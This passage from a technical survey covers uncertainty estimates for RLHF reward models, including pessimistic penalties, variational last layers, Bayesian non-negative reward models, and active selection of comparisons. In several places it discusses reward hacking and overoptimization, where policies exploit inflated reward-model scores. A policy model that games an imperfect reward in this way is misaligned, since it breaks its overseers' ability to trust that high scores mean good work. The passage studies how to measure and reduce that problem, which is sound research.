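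With a fixed dataset, there are two reasons to be pessimistic and lower uncertain rewards. Reward models usually supply a point estimate from an imperfect model, so the highest-scoring response may have scored well by chance. A very bad response may also do more harm than a very good one does good. The first reason would not apply if the prior and likelihood were exactly right, because the posterior mean would already account for scores that are high by chance, and the response with the highest mean would on average be as good as predicted.

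Zhu and colleagues prove that always picking the response with the highest maximum-likelihood score can fail. In a problem with four possible responses, this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are used to fit the scores. A pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that a policy trained on the plain estimate matches the guarantees of optimistic methods online and pessimistic ones offline. Online, its total regret over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$. Offline, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, if the data cover one good policy.

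The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective, while the policy that fails in Zhu and colleagues' example has no such penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty never writes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the starting policy. It therefore can't put all its weight on one response that the data barely cover, but this protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. Wu and colleagues' online regret bound for general preferences contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ but about 485 million at AdvPO's setting of 0.05. With a weak KL penalty, the bound gives little assurance that the plain estimate is safe.

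### The variance penalty on a linear head

Hahami and colleagues use the pessimistic formula to connect three existing rules for ensembles. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean as $\beta$ grows, and the lowest member's score as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. In between, if the scores are Gaussian, it is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Developers usually tune that multiple, but the formula fixes it at $1/(2\beta)$.

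The paper has no experiments with language models. Its only illustration is an artificial ensemble of ten members, eight of which give a suspect response a high reward while two give it a low one. If those scores are 2 and $-2$, the mean is 1.2. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact pessimistic reward is $-1.6$, but the Gaussian formula gives $-4.5$, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because they have too few members to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They find a Bayesian last layer especially attractive because its posterior is already Gaussian and needs no sampling.

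On a linear head, though, the result of a variance penalty depends on the origin of the feature space. Take the two responses $(3,5)$ and $(2,5)$ under the Laplace posterior from the worked example. The first response's mean reward is higher by 0.88, and the reward variances are 29.7 and 27.1. With $\beta = 1$, the penalties differ by 1.3, so the second response scores higher, even though the first has an 89% probability of being better. Subtracting the second response's embedding from both reduces its variance to zero and the first one's to 0.52. The first response's penalty is then only 0.26, and it scores higher by 0.62. A variance penalty therefore needs a reference as much as AdvPO does.

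The formula also gives every response its own adversary, which brings back the contradictory assumptions about formality. A single adversary that changes the distribution over the head's weights avoids this. The penalty is then $g^\top H^{-1} g/(2\beta)$, where $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is the variance of the policy's average lead. This penalty has the same form as AdvPO's, except that it grows with the variance instead of the standard deviation.

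Fixing the multiple at $1/(2\beta)$ does not remove the need for tuning. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 10 times the variance, so a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 2.5 points, or five standard deviations. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's coefficient could differ from the policy's and say they set the two equal for simplicity. Because the penalty is proportional to the variance, it also squares any error in the size of the error bars. The mismatched prior described earlier for *RewardUQ* made the error bars about 250 times as long in directions without data, which would multiply this penalty by about 62,000.

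## Variational last layers in reward models

The Laplace approximation and AdvPO both add uncertainty to a reward model after training, so the uncertainty does not affect the features. Variational inference instead finds a posterior by optimisation, and developers can train the body on the same objective.

### Fitting a distribution by optimisation

Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions, such as all Gaussians over the head's weights $w$, and looks for the member $q$ closest to the true posterior. Measuring that distance directly would require the posterior itself. An identity gets around the problem:

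$$\log p(\text{data}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\text{data}\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}).$$

The first term measures how well weights drawn from $q$ explain the data, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. The left side, the log evidence, does not depend on $q$, so raising the sum of these two terms must shrink the last term, the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior. This divergence is never negative, so the sum never exceeds the log evidence.

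For a Bradley–Terry head and a Gaussian $q$ with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\lambda m = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_q[1-p_i]\, d_i, \qquad S^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_q[p_i(1-p_i)]\, d_i d_i^\top .$$

These are the Laplace equations, except that the variational Gaussian averages over weights drawn from $q$ instead of evaluating $p_i$ at the peak of the posterior. In the worked example with three comparisons, this averaging corrects for the skew that made the Laplace mean too low.

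### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, put a Gaussian $q$ on the last layer of a network and maximise the lower bound over $m$, $S$ and the weights of the body together. For numerical ratings with noise variance $v$, each example contributes

$$\log \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid m\cdot z_i,\, v) - \frac{z_i^\top S z_i}{2v}.$$

The first term is the ordinary regression loss. The second penalises the head's uncertainty about the response. Its gradient reaches the body, so training can reduce the penalty by moving training responses into directions where $S$ is small. The body's weights remain a point estimate, however, and the second term does not specify how the body should represent texts outside the training set.

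Researchers could already train features by maximising the exact evidence, but that requires the whole dataset at every step and can make the posterior far too narrow. The variational bound is a sum over examples, so it works with small batches. Harrison and colleagues expected that joint training might also make the posterior too narrow, but report that the randomness of the batches prevented this in practice. They also describe a version that freezes a trained body and fits only $m$ and $S$.

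For a single output, a full covariance matrix takes on the order of $D^2$ operations per example, and a diagonal one takes on the order of $D$. Training with these formulas doesn't require sampling $w$. For ratings, the bound is exact when $q$ equals the true posterior.

With a logistic likelihood, the average of $\log\sigma(w\cdot d)$ has no closed form. For classification, Harrison and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to replace the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. They do not treat comparisons, but the same step applied to a feature difference $d$ gives

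$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log \sigma(w\cdot d)] \;\ge\; \log\sigma\!\big(m\cdot d - \tfrac12\, d^\top S d\big).$$

In effect, training subtracts half the variance from every margin. This takes little compute, but the bound is loose and overstates how much information each comparison provides. In the equation for $S^{-1}$, the weight $p(1-p)$ becomes one minus the probability on the right-hand side of the bound. At even odds with little uncertainty, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the comparison counts twice. The table shows the effect in the worked example.

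| Posterior for the weight on detail | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Laplace | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Variational, accurate average | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Variational, sampling-free bound | 1.04 | 0.64 |

It is essential to subtract the embeddings before applying the bound. If a developer entered the two responses as two classes, the bound would contain the variance of each reward separately, including the variance from everything the responses share. For the two very formal responses from earlier, with embeddings $(3,5)$ and $(2,5)$ and the Laplace posterior, the true average is −0.40. The bound on the difference gives −0.43, while the bound on separate rewards gives about −15. The loose bound is unnecessary for a reward model, because the margin is a single number and a few evaluation points are enough to compute the average accurately.

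Harrison and colleagues tested the method on regression, image classification, bandits and predicting the sentiment of movie reviews. For the reviews, they compared the variational layers with a small ordinary network, using frozen embeddings from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. With few training examples, the variational layers' probabilities were much better calibrated.

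The image tests compared variational last layers with a last-layer Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.040 for joint variational training, 0.063 for a variational layer on frozen features, 0.107 for the plain network and 0.210 for Laplace. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Laplace was best at 0.010, and the two variational versions scored 0.022 and 0.024. Neither approximation was reliably better in these tests, none of which involved a reward model, and training the body jointly improved calibration only modestly over freezing it.

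### A reward model with random features and random weights

Duan, Rong and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. BNRM also trains the body through a variational objective, but with different distributions. For each response, it replaces the embedding $z$ with a random vector $\theta$ of 1,024 non-negative factors. The head's weights $w$ are also random and non-negative, and all responses share them. The reward is $w\cdot\theta$, and the likelihood is still Bradley–Terry.

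The design borrows from topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of a few topics. Each factor can only increase the reward, and Duan and colleagues want only a few to be active per response. They hope that this separates qualities such as clear instructions from superficial ones such as length, and that the shared weights then suppress the superficial factors.

Both $\theta$ and $w$ have Gamma priors. Their approximate posteriors are Weibull distributions, which cover positive numbers and have a shape $k$ and a scale $\ell$. For each response, small layers on top of the body compute $k$ and $\ell$ for every factor. Training then proceeds as follows:

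1. Pass both responses through the body and compute their shapes and scales.
2. Draw a uniform random number $u$ for each factor and set $\theta = \ell\,(-\log(1-u))^{1/k}$.
3. Draw $w$ from its own Weibull distributions in the same way.
4. Compute both rewards and the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. Add the divergences of $\theta$ and $w$ from their priors, multiplied by a coefficient $\eta$.
6. Update the body and all the Weibull parameters by gradient descent.

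Step 2 makes the sample a smooth function of $k$ and $\ell$, so gradients can pass through it. The scale comes from a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for any negative input and so switches many factors off.

The standard deviation of a Weibull variable is proportional to its scale. In BNRM, $k$ is always above 1, so a factor's standard deviation never exceeds its mean. An unfamiliar response that activates few factors therefore gets a low reward with a narrow distribution. The low reward may be usefully cautious, but one could not tell from the model's uncertainty that the response is unfamiliar. The posterior over $w$ also treats the weights as independent, whereas the Gaussian posteriors above can represent weights that the data determine only in combination.

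Duan and colleagues set $\eta$ to $10^{-5}$ for both divergences. Because the loss is an average over comparisons, a true lower bound would divide the divergence of $w$ by the number of comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, its weight would be $2.5\times10^{-5}$, so $10^{-5}$ is the right order of magnitude for $w$. But each response has its own $\theta$, so the divergence of $\theta$ should keep its full weight. The objective as written makes the prior on $\theta$ about 100,000 times weaker than in the probabilistic model, so the spread of $\theta$ depends almost entirely on how it affects the ranking of the training pairs.

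### Accuracy and overoptimization

Duan and colleagues trained reward models on samples from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, starting from two Google models with about two billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. The ensemble averages three ordinary reward models. InfoRM encodes each response as a compressed random representation but keeps no distribution over the head's weights.

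| Body and number of comparisons | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Ensemble | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

BNRM's lead over the ordinary model shrinks from 8 points to 2 with the stronger body and more data. The method seems most useful when data are scarce or noisy. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, BNRM matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. When Duan and colleagues flipped a quarter of the 40,000 labels, the ordinary Gemma 2 model fell from 75.7% to 67.5%, while BNRM scored 80.6%. BNRM scored slightly lower with clean labels, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

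They also tested for length bias on pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still well below chance. The model evidently still usually scores the worse response higher, for reasons that the correlation with length does not capture.

The clearest test of overoptimization is best-of-$n$ selection with up to 405 responses per prompt. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and provided the "true" reward. On Gemma 2, the learned scores of all three methods rose with $n$, and the ordinary reward model gave the highest scores. But the responses it selected had the lowest true reward, and BNRM's had the highest. The 7-billion-parameter model had also been trained on Unified-Feedback, so the test partly measures how well each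 small model learned that dataset's preferences.

The reinforcement-learning results are weaker. For these, Duan and colleagues put a BNRM head on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and updated only the head, so this experiment does not test joint training. RewardBench accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. They then used the model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and measured accuracy on eight standard benchmarks.

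For Llama 3.1, the reported average rose from 62.8% to 75.0%, but the starting model's eight scores average 67.5%, so the gain is 7.5 points. Two benchmarks, one of trivia questions and one of reading comprehension, account for 7.0 of those points. The trivia score rose by 39 points. Training on a reward for general quality is unlikely to add that much knowledge, so a change in how the policy formats its answers seems a likelier cause. For the other policy, the recomputed averages are 62.1% before training and 62.3% after, and several other reward models gave better results, up to 63.9%.

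GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama policy to the original in 50% of cases and the original in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained policy in 51% and the original in 31%. Both comparisons show that PPO with BNRM improves a policy, but neither includes a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

### Sparsity or the posterior?

BNRM simultaneously makes the factors non-negative and sparse, adds random noise to them, and puts a posterior on the head's weights. Duan and colleagues did not test a version with the same non-negative factors but no sampling, which would show how much the distributions contribute. The evidence they do report suggests that the posterior contributes little.

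The most relevant experiment varies $\eta$. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, reducing $\eta$ to $10^{-6}$, which made the priors ten times weaker, gave the worst overall results of any value tried. RewardBench accuracy was still 72.7%, about the same as in the main experiment, so the 8-point gain on that benchmark remained. InfoRM also achieved most of that gain without a posterior over the head.

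Some of BNRM's gain may come from its higher learning rate rather than its design. It trained at five times the baselines' learning rate in the small-model experiments and at ten times for the 8-billion-parameter model. Duan and colleagues note that BNRM passed 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half. They attribute this to sparsity, but a higher learning rate could produce the same pattern.

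Individual factors are easier to inspect than ordinary embedding features, and inspecting them reveals a problem with non-negative weights. GPT-5 interpreted one of the 20 factors with the largest weights as poor safety behaviour and low-quality replies. This factor activates most strongly on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because its weight cannot be negative, activating it raises the reward, so the model can penalise such a refusal only through lower activations of other factors.

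Duan and colleagues did not test whether BNRM's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar responses or predicts errors. The variational layer may still be worth using for accuracy alone, since it adds only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Heads that output a mean and a variance

BNRM's random $\theta$ resembles an older idea, that the reward of each response is itself a random variable. In 1927 Louis Thurstone modelled this reward as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the variances of the two rewards add when an annotator compares two responses. A reward model can implement this with a head that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_r$.

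The second output differs from the error bar of a Bayesian last layer, $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, though the two are easy to confuse. The error bar depends on which comparisons are in the training set, and it shrinks as they accumulate. The variance output, like the mean, is a prediction from weights that each have a single fitted value. If annotators really disagree about a response, more data should make $\sigma_r$ more accurate without making it smaller. On an unfamiliar response, $\sigma_r$ is an extrapolation that may be as wrong as $\mu$.

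Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train both the mean and the variance of the reward on ordinary comparisons. Their model, PURM, averages the Bradley–Terry probability over a Gaussian margin with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. Training reduces the variance on pairs the model ranks correctly, where a larger variance lowers the probability of the observed label, and increases it on pairs the model ranks wrongly, where a larger variance raises that probability.

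A single comparison cannot separate the two outputs, though. By the earlier approximation for averaged probabilities, a margin of 1 with no spread and a margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.8 both give a 73% probability of a win. Only patterns across many pairs can distinguish them.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues do not use $\sigma_r$ as their measure of uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two responses whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$ and whose variances add up to $s^2$, this is

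$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-\Delta^2/(4s^2)} .$$

They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, all unlike the training data. The overlap was higher on these than on familiar conversations, while the spread of a five-model ensemble and the variance output of another model, BRME, stayed about the same. That supports the concern about variance outputs, but a rise in overlap doesn't show that the model lacks data either. Overlap within a dataset is high whenever the model gives the responses similar scores, including when the responses are equally good.

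The overlap is a strange penalty for individual responses because it shrinks as their scores move apart. Suppose all standard deviations are 1. Two responses whose mean scores differ by 1 point have an overlap of 0.88, and two that differ by 5 points have an overlap of 0.04. With the penalty coefficient of 10 that Sun, Cheng and colleagues chose, the penalties are 8.8 and 0.4 points, so a response with an inflated score would receive hardly any penalty. Increasing one response's standard deviation to 10 while the means are equal also lowers the overlap, from 1 to 0.44.

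The penalty still worked well in the PPO experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy. With it, the policy's best win rate against GPT-4o's responses was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and 50.3% with the best ensemble method. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the ordinary model, and subtracting $\sigma_r$ instead of the overlap worked less well. Given how the penalty treats high scores, the improvement probably doesn't come from caution about inflated rewards.

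BRME, short for Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles, comes from Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. It puts five heads on one body, each with a mean and a standard deviation, and trains each head on a different fifth of the data. An ordinary reward model first supplies a target score $t$ for each response. Each head then draws a reward from its Gaussian and minimises the squared distance to the target, which on average equals

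$$(\mu - t)^2 + \sigma_r^2 .$$

This loss is smallest at $\sigma_r = 0$, however far $\mu$ is from the target, so the standard deviation would shrink just as much for a head with poor predictions. Yan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the shrinkage as growing confidence. A standard Gaussian likelihood would avoid the problem by dividing the squared error by the variance, so a head with large errors would need a large $\sigma_r$.

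During policy training, BRME combines the mean from the head with the smallest $\sigma_r$ and the lowest reward from any of the five heads. After 800 steps of PPO, average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 1.1 points higher with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on these two values than with the first alone. The improvement comes from adding the lowest reward, as in an ordinary ensemble, so it is not evidence that the standard deviations measure confidence.

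## Two comparisons of last-layer methods with alternatives

Most of the papers so far compare one last-layer method with a few baselines. Two papers cover more methods. Shen and colleagues test eight rules for choosing which comparisons to label, and *RewardUQ* tests four ways of estimating the uncertainty in a reward.

### D-optimal selection

A developer who can afford a few hundred labels has to choose them from a pool of many thousands of unlabelled pairs. D-optimality, a criterion from the classical theory of experimental design, picks the batch that gives the head's precision matrix $H$ the largest determinant. The determinant matters because it fixes the posterior's entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. For a Gaussian posterior over $D$ weights,

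$$\text{entropy} = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi e) - \frac12\log\det H,$$

so the batch with the largest determinant leaves the least uncertainty about the weights. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts the same point geometrically: a larger determinant means a confidence ellipsoid with a smaller volume.

As noted earlier, one new comparison multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the margin. The entropy therefore falls by

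$$\tfrac12\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,s^2\big).$$

A pair scores well only if the winner is hard to predict, which makes $p(1-p)$ large, and the two responses differ a lot in features whose weights are still uncertain, which makes $s^2$ large.

The posterior from the worked example is based on three comparisons that differed only in detail. Applying it to a pool of three pairs shows how this rule differs from simpler ones.

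| Feature difference (detail, formality) | Predicted probability | Gap in score | Growth of unweighted determinant | Growth of weighted determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.52 | 0.09 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 |
| (6, 0) | 0.995 | 5.28 | ×6.14 | ×1.09 |
| (1, 2) | 0.71 | 0.88 | ×5.14 | ×1.94 |

Choosing the pair with predicted odds closest to even selects the first pair, whose responses are almost identical, so a label would add almost no information. Choosing the largest score gap selects the second pair, as does the unweighted determinant, although the model already predicts the answer with near certainty. D-optimality selects the third pair, the only one whose responses differ in formality.

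The formula can overestimate how much a comparison reduces entropy. For a pair at even odds whose margin has a standard deviation of 10, it gives a reduction of 1.6 nats, but the answer to a yes-or-no question can convey at most 0.69. The error arises because $p(1-p)$ uses only the fitted weights, which give the two responses even odds, while most other plausible weights strongly favor one response or the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, notes that optimal designs often rely on local approximations of this kind to the reward model.

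Shen and colleagues preferred the determinant to two other classical criteria. A-optimality minimises the sum of the weights' variances, which means inverting the matrix, and G-optimality minimises the variance of predictions, which means specifying in advance which responses to predict. The determinant has a further advantage with learned features, whose scale is arbitrary. If retraining doubles every feature and halves every weight, the determinant of every batch grows by the same factor, and the ranking of batches stays the same. (A fixed prior term in $H$ breaks this invariance, though only slightly once data are plentiful.)

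Finding the best batch of 500 among 20,000 candidates is a combinatorial problem with far too many possibilities to check. Shen and colleagues give each candidate an adjustable weight, start with every weight at 1, and ask how fast the determinant would fall if one candidate's weight were reduced. The candidates with the steepest fall go into the batch. Working out the derivative shows that this ranks candidate $i$ by

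$$p_i(1-p_i)\; d_i^\top H_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\, d_i,$$

where $H_{\text{pool}}$ is the information matrix of the whole pool. The score is high for informative pairs that few others in the pool resemble. Each score is independent of which other pairs make the batch, however, so two copies of the same unusual pair would both get in. A greedy search that updates the matrix after every pick would notice the duplicate. With the 64 features that Shen and colleagues used, it would take about $4\times10^{10}$ multiplications per batch, which is still trivial for a GPU.

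### Eight selection rules compared

The 64 features came from a small three-layer network that read stored embeddings of the prompt and response. Shen and colleagues took the embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B, kept these language models frozen, and retrained the whole small network after each batch of labels. They compared eight rules:

- D-optimality for the new batch alone
- "past-aware" D-optimality, which adds the information from earlier labels
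- the same determinant without the factors $p(1-p)$
- entropy sampling, which takes the pairs nearest to even odds
- maximum difference, which takes the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward
- a coreset method, which looks for a small subset that would yield nearly the same model as the full pool
- BatchBALD, which uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate how much a batch of labels would reveal about the network's parameters
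- random choice

Shen and colleagues used the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic HH, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. They used open reward models in place of annotators. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs of responses, and used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs. They tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well each model ranked the responses to a prompt and the true reward of the response it ranked highest.

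Both D-optimal rules outperformed the other rules on both measures, and their results varied less over five runs. Training was unstable with several of the other rules. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped the D-optimal rules but had no clear effect on the rest. Doubling the number of features or of prompts per round changed little.

The unweighted determinant, which differs from the D-optimal rule only in omitting the factors $p(1-p)$, did worse than that rule, so omitting them seems to harm the choice of pairs as well as the length of the error bars. BatchBALD also did worse. It aims for the same reduction in entropy but treats the whole network as Bayesian instead of only the last layer. Shen and colleagues suggest that fitting a single value for each lower-layer weight removes a source of instability, because a fully Bayesian treatment also needs priors on all of those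 weights.

The most surprising result is that the two D-optimal rules were the top two, even though only the past-aware rule uses the actual posterior. The other measures information without using any labels from earlier rounds. The rules probably performed similarly because each round drew new prompts from the same source. With only 64 features, a few hundred labels cover every direction, and later rounds cover them in roughly the same proportions. Accounting for past labels should matter more when the head has thousands of features or when the prompts change over time.

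All the rules improved when they could pair responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved most. The formula for the fall in entropy gives a possible explanation. Two answers to one prompt that score about the same are often similar texts, like the first pair in the table, so $s^2$ is small, whereas two answers to unrelated prompts can score the same and still differ in most features. The D-optimal rules already favor such differences, so they had less to gain, but they still finished ahead. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across prompts assume a single reward scale for all prompts, and that the reward may change too abruptly between prompts for what is learned from one to help with another.

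### Pairs whose winner is already clear

A year later, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, objected that D-optimality looks at the width of a margin's confidence interval and hardly at its position. If the interval runs from 2 to 6, the winner is settled, and narrowing the interval won't change the predicted order. Their own rule labels the pair with the largest value of

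$$\beta s - |m|,$$

where $m$ is the estimated margin and $\beta s$ the half-width of its interval. This value is positive only while the interval contains zero.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose that each of $d$ pairs depends on a separate feature, and that every true margin is 1 except one, which is $\varepsilon$. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to determine the winner of every pair. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs 200. D-optimal selection would also spread its labels evenly in this example.

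Zhao and Jun tested selection rules on Anthropic HH with the dataset's human labels, using a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings and labelling 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Entropy sampling started slowly but eventually came close to their own rule, which performed best overall. They attribute the stall to the fact that D-optimal design does not use the labels it collects, but their formula for it includes the slope of the logistic function at the current estimate, which depends on the labels. A better explanation may be that this slope changes too little with the margin. It falls only from 0.25 to 0.20 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, so a pair with a settled winner keeps most of its value under the D-optimal criterion.

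Identifying the better response in every pair isn't always worth the labels, though, because choosing the wrong one when two responses differ by 0.1 points loses only 0.1 points. When Zhao and Jun used the trained heads to pick the best of eight responses, the advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. D-optimality remains a reasonable choice for selecting good responses, but it probably uses too many labels on easy pairs when the goal is to rank close ones.

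### Four kinds of error bar

*RewardUQ* leaves selection aside and asks how good the error bars themselves are. Its four methods attach uncertainty at different places in the model.

| Method | Source of the spread in rewards | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior over one linear head | Frozen |
| Small-network heads | 20 two-layer networks on the same embedding | Frozen |
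| LoRA adapters | 8 sets of small added weights, each with a linear head | Adapted |
| Dropout on an implicit reward | 20 random masks before the output layer of a policy | Fine-tuned |

The last method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy implies a reward for each response, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. Masking random features changes that ratio, and the spread across masks serves as the error bar.

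Two heads in an ensemble can agree about every comparison and still give scores that are 5 points apart, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward. This gap would increase the standard deviation used to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which keeps every head's scores centred near zero. Another penalty keeps each head's weights close to their random starting values, so that the heads don't all converge on the same function.

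The bodies were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The two methods that change the body were tested only up to 4 billion because they need more computation. Each method was trained on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 pairs labeled by an AI judge; a Skywork set with 77,000; and the set for the Tulu 3 model with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, with scores averaged over its categories of chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

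### What the ranking score rewards

To compare methods by a single number, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $T$ the share that it ranks both correctly and confidently, and $F$ the share that it ranks wrongly but confidently. The ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{T}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{F}{(1-a) + \alpha a}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2 .$$

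At $\alpha = 0$ the score depends only on whether confidence goes with correctness. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $T - F$, and accuracy matters much more.

At the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.2$, a model with no error bars can outscore one whose error bars are useful. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and is confident about half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, and it scores 0.37. A model with the same accuracy but no error bars counts as confident about everything and scores 0.40. At $\alpha = 0$, the two would score 0.30 and zero. A high ranking score is weak evidence of useful error bars unless it is reported with the model's accuracy and the shares of correct and wrong predictions that were confident.

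Two calibration measures complement the ranking score. Expected calibration error sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and averages the gap between the prediction and the actual frequency of wins. These probabilities come from the point estimates of the rewards, so the width of the error bars does not affect this measure. Expected bound calibration error measures how far the actual frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. It can be zero for bounds too wide to be useful, but the ranking score tends to favour narrow bounds, so the bound error and the ranking score partly offset each other. When tuning each method on UltraFeedback, *RewardUQ* chose the settings with the highest ranking score among those with a calibration error of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01.

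### Where the linear head did well

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small-network heads scored higher when UltraFeedback was the training set. *RewardUQ* therefore does not recommend a single method.

UltraFeedback was also the dataset used for tuning. The search covered 27 combinations of settings for the small-network heads and nine for the linear head, and the chosen settings were then used on the other two datasets. The linear head's lead on those two may come partly from having less to tune, which would be a practical advantage separate from better uncertainty.

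The choice of body had a larger effect than the choice of method. Starting with a Skywork model, which had already learned to judge responses, greatly improved both accuracy and the share of confident, correct predictions for the two methods with frozen bodies. On generic Qwen 3 bodies, these methods fell behind the LoRA adapters and dropout, which can reshape the features during training. This also helps explain the design that Shen and colleagues used. Their bodies were generic too, but they trained a small network between the embedding and the linear head, so the comparisons could still shape the features.

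The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as the model bodies grew. Accuracy improved or levelled off, but confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models.

The methods differed little in calibration. The calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply in one case, for the small-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 body. The smallest models mostly predicted probabilities near one half, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it.

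### How the linear head's error bars were built

Several choices in *RewardUQ* specifically affect the linear head. The first is the multiplier that turns a standard deviation into an interval, which is 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the small-network heads and dropout. Suppose the errors in two rewards are independent and equally large. With a multiplier of 0.5, the intervals separate once the difference between the rewards exceeds 0.7 standard deviations of that difference, when the order still has a 24% chance of being wrong. With a multiplier of 2, they separate at 2.8 standard deviations, when the chance of a wrong order is 0.2%. Errors on two answers to the same prompt usually share a large component, which makes separation a stricter test with either multiplier.

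The methods may well need different multipliers, because the spread of 20 trained networks and the width of a Laplace posterior are on different scales. But the ranking score depends directly on how often intervals overlap, so the hand-set widths affect the comparison. Plotting each method's confident mistakes against its confident correct predictions over a range of multipliers would remove the dependence on any one setting.

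The second choice is the unweighted precision matrix, which saves computation mainly when labels arrive in rounds. Here each head was trained once on a fixed dataset, so including the weights would have required only one extra pass over the stored embeddings.

The third is the mismatched prior described earlier. With $n$ comparisons, the fitted weights correspond to a prior precision of $n\lambda$, while the error bars use $\lambda$. If the code follows the equations, this mismatch and the missing weights distort the error bars in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how well the data cover a feature.

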